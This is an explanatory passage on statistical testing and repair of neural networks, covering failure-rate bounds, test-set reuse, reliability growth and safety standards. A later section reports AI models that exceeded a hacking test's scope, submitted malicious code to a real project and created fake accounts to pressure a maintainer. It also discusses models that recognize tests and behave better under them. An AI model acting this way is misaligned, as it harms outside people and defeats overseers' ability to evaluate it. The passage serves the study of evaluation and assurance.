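The repair also helps only if it has almost no side effects. The network used to handle 990,000 of the million uses correctly. Breaking 0.01% of those would add 99 failures and leave the network worse overall, and nearly every patch described so far breaks a much larger share. Gains and losses would balance only if the repair broke about one in a million.

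The developer can't learn any of this from the list of 500 failures, because the generator can produce thousands of images of a situation whether it occurs every minute or once in a lifetime. To find out how often it occurs, the developer needs information about use, such as recordings from deployed systems.

### What fresh tests can support

The most direct way to estimate the failure rate is to freeze the repaired network and run it on new inputs drawn from the operational distribution. If it fails on a share p of uses, the chance that it gets n independent inputs right is

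$$(1-p)^n$$

Frankl and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that a program survives n uses. Suppose all n inputs pass. A high failure rate would make this result very unlikely, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 inputs without a failure. If one input fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of inputs tested, so the same claim takes about 4,700 inputs. The 95% confidence level means that a network whose failure rate is above 0.1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

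The bound offers only modest protection when a network is used heavily. A network that fails on 0.1% of uses has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure. Much lower failure rates become impossible to demonstrate this way, since a bound of one in a billion would take three billion inputs. Frankl and colleagues note that debug testing might achieve such a rate but couldn't demonstrate it.

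In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini ask how much trust passing tests justify, given how likely a program's faults are to cause failures during testing. If every possible fault in a program caused a failure at least once in 100 uses, about 300 passes would be strong evidence that it had no faults. Neural networks have no such minimum failure rate per fault, because a failure can depend on a combination of features that hardly ever occurs. Passing tests on 3,000 inputs therefore supports a claim about a network's failure rate, but not the stronger claim that it has no faults.

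Even that claim depends on conditions that are easy to miss:

- **The inputs must be independent.** At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover 100 seconds of driving, which is closer to one test than to 3,000.
- **The oracle must catch the failures.** If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 0.125% for 3,000 inputs.
- **The inputs must come from use.** If a network passes 3,000 images from a test generator, the bound applies to that generator's images.

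A low overall bound also doesn't rule out a much higher failure rate in rare conditions. If 1% of uses occur in fog, 3,000 random inputs include about 30 foggy ones. If the network handles all of those correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in fog is still about 10%. A developer who repaired the network for fog would need to test it on 3,000 independent foggy inputs without a failure to claim a bound of 0.1% there.

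A proof can replace sampling when someone can state the right answer for a whole region of inputs, as in the aircraft rules. Guarantees for individually listed images don't improve the estimate, because those images are in the repair set.

### Using the same test set again

The 3/n bound assumes that the test results had no influence on the network. Reusing one test set for every new repair gradually undermines that assumption, but developers are tempted to do it because labelled inputs from use are expensive.

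The mildest case is a choice among repairs prepared in advance. If a developer runs k candidates on the same n inputs, each bad candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. To keep the total chance at 5%, each may have only 0.05/k, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{\ln(20k)}{n}$$

For 20 candidates this is about 6/n, so 3,000 inputs support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

It gets much worse when each result shapes the next repair. Suppose the developer learns only how many of the 3,000 inputs failed, revises the network, and tests again. Twenty such reports could lead to as many as 3,001²⁰ different networks, one for each possible sequence of counts. Allowing for all of them gives

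$$p \approx \frac{20\ln(3001) + 3}{3000} \approx 5.4\%$$

even if the final network passes every input. This is a worst case, and ordinary reuse probably does much less harm. But a developer who looks at which inputs failed and adds them to the repair set is left with no bound at all, since a lookup table could now pass the whole test set and fail in use as often as before.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The reusable holdout*. In one simulation they gave the data random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Using the test set to choose variables still produced a test score well above 50%. Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares the score on the training data with the score on the test set. If the two are close, it reports the training score, and otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. Each reported score then reveals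 little about the individual test inputs, so the test set stays useful for many more rounds.

Thresholdout is better suited to comparing accuracies than to confirming that failures are rare. Enough noise to hide individual inputs would also hide the difference between zero and three failures in 3,000 inputs. To support a claim of a low failure rate, it is safer to use each test set once, then move its failures into the next repair set and collect new inputs. Twenty cycles, each bounding the failure rate at 0.1%, would take about 60,000 labelled inputs.

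### Why past repairs don't predict the next one

Reliability-growth models offer a cheaper route. They use the history of failures and fixes to predict the current failure rate, without a large new test after every change. An early one, by Jelinski and Moranda (1972), assumes that a program starts with N faults that each add the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that every fix removes exactly one. After i fixes, the failure rate is

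$$\lambda_i = \varphi\,(N - i)$$

If a program has ten faults that each cause failures on 0.1% of uses, its failure rate starts at 1%. The model predicts that four fixes will lower it to 0.6%. Later models relax some of these assumptions, but the basic ones still predict that fixes will lower the failure rate.

It is risky to assume that fixing failures makes a network more accurate. Arachne's repairs of mixed CIFAR-10 failures slightly reduced the network's accuracy on average, although a model that counts fixes would have predicted an improvement.

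Side effects can also bring progress to a halt. Suppose every repair fixes a share r of the failures that occur in use and breaks a share b of the inputs the network gets right. If the failure rate is p before the repair, it becomes

$$p' = (1-r)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

The rate stops falling once the two effects balance, which happens at

$$p^{*} = \frac{b}{r+b}$$

If each repair fixes half of all failures and breaks 0.1% of correct inputs, a network's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.60% after one repair and 0.40% after two. These early results would fit an optimistic reliability growth model quite well, but the failure rate never falls below about 0.2%, however many repairs follow.

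The formula treats r and b as constant, though they will vary somewhat across real repairs. It shows that a developer must measure both rates on fresh operational inputs, over many repairs, before trusting a growth curve. The model should then predict the failures in the next batch of inputs before anyone runs them. Failures from a test generator can't replace these measurements, because the time a search takes to find a failure has no fixed relation to how often that failure occurs in use. A generator may also stop finding failures because the repair works only against that generator.

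### What safety guidance asks for

Published safety guidance mostly leaves these calculations to the developer. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Developers must keep the safety case up to date as the product changes. The standard doesn't set a pass mark such as a maximum failure rate.

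ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also relies on an assurance argument. It covers the period after release, when problems observed on the road can lead to further analysis, changes and testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before they enter service. Under it, developers should evaluate the trained model on test data kept separate from the data used to develop it.

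A developer who patches a network's weights has to go through the safety case and mark every claim that relies on results from the old weights. Some claims will still hold, for instance those about the cameras or a separate emergency brake, but a claim about the network's own failure rate needs new results. The developer also has to remove any inputs used in the repair set from the test data to keep the two sets separate.

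### Models that can recognize a test

Tests of language models can also mislead because a model may detect signs that a task is a test and behave differently as a result. An input that the model can distinguish from real use isn't a draw from the operational distribution, even if it covers the same subject.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s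 incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

Even if Opus 5.5 didn't recognize that it was being tested, its observed rate of zero doesn't show that its true rate is zero. Its 300 runs would put an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate if they were independent, but they were three repeats of the same 100 tasks. If a model tends to behave the same way each time it is given a task, the bound is closer to 3%, and it applies only to tasks like these. The data therefore can't distinguish Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.1, but the gap between either of them and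 Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the task was a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed.

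Simple arithmetic shows why the attack rate can't settle the matter. If a model recognizes a share a of the tests, then

$$\text{observed rate} = a \cdot r_{\text{recognized}} + (1-a)\cdot r_{\text{unrecognized}}$$

Suppose one model attacks in 1% of runs whether or not it recognizes the test. Another recognizes 98% of the tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in half of the other 2%. Both attack in 1% of test runs. In real use, where there is no test to recognize, the first would attack in 1% of similar situations and the second in up to 50%.

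The published accounts also describe no repair that would explain the drop. AISI compared separately released models, and its report describes no retraining or patch based on the incident's failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, which would not change how a model acts inside AISI's simulation. The post also names two alignment problems behind the incidents, reasoning biased towards continuing a task and a willingness to do harm to achieve a narrow goal. The case is therefore useful for interpreting before-and-after comparisons, but it doesn't show whether repair works.

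Looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test would be of limited help, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two earlier models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. The question may prompt the answer, so the 45.5% figure doesn't prove that the model had recognized the test while working on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of test recognition barely correlate, with only one of 15 correlations significant, so a low score on one measure is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

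Tests can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. It may have attacked more readily because it treated the targets as unreal. That doesn't fully excuse the attacks, because a model can make the same mistake about real targets, as Mythos 5 did when it described real people as simulated during the original incident.

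Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with up to 16 added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Training a model on failures from tests it can recognize could make the problem worse. The training examples would share the signs that reveal a test, so the model could lower its attack rate by becoming cautious only when those signs are present. An image classifier has the same defect if it learns to handle only the fog that one program's filter adds. To detect this defect, a developer needs test tasks that look real to the model, or a record of what the repaired model does in use.

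### What testing and fixing can achieve

Known failures may still be worth fixing, because some failures are worse than others. In the example with 500 failures, suppose each of the 9,999 ordinary failures causes one unit of harm, and the rare one is a fatal crash that causes 20,000. Repairing the network for the rare situation then removes two thirds of the expected harm but barely changes the failure rate. Frankl and colleagues leave consequences out of their analysis, but point out that it could be applied separately to failures of a given severity.

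Searching has the clearest advantage over random testing when failures are rare. A developer would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million situation at least once. A generator that produces that situation in one test out of 20 would need about 60 tests.

For more common failures, it may be best to start with debug testing and switch to operational testing later. Frankl and colleagues give an example with one large failure region that causes 0.1% of uses to fail and 19 small ones that cause 0.01% each. Debug testing is good at finding the large region and very poor at finding the others. After 400 tests, it leaves an expected failure rate of 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the rate is 0.07% for operational testing and 0.19% for debug testing, because operational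 testing keeps finding the small regions that the debug tester's intuition misses.

Fresh tests can also confirm that a repair helped, and this takes far fewer labels than bounding the failure rate. The developer runs the old and new networks on the same new inputs from use. When both classifiers give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements need labels. Suppose that among 10,000 images, the repair fixed 40 and broke 20, so the developer had to label little more than 60. If repairs and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. If the old network failed on 100 of the 10,000 images, the estimated failure rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%.
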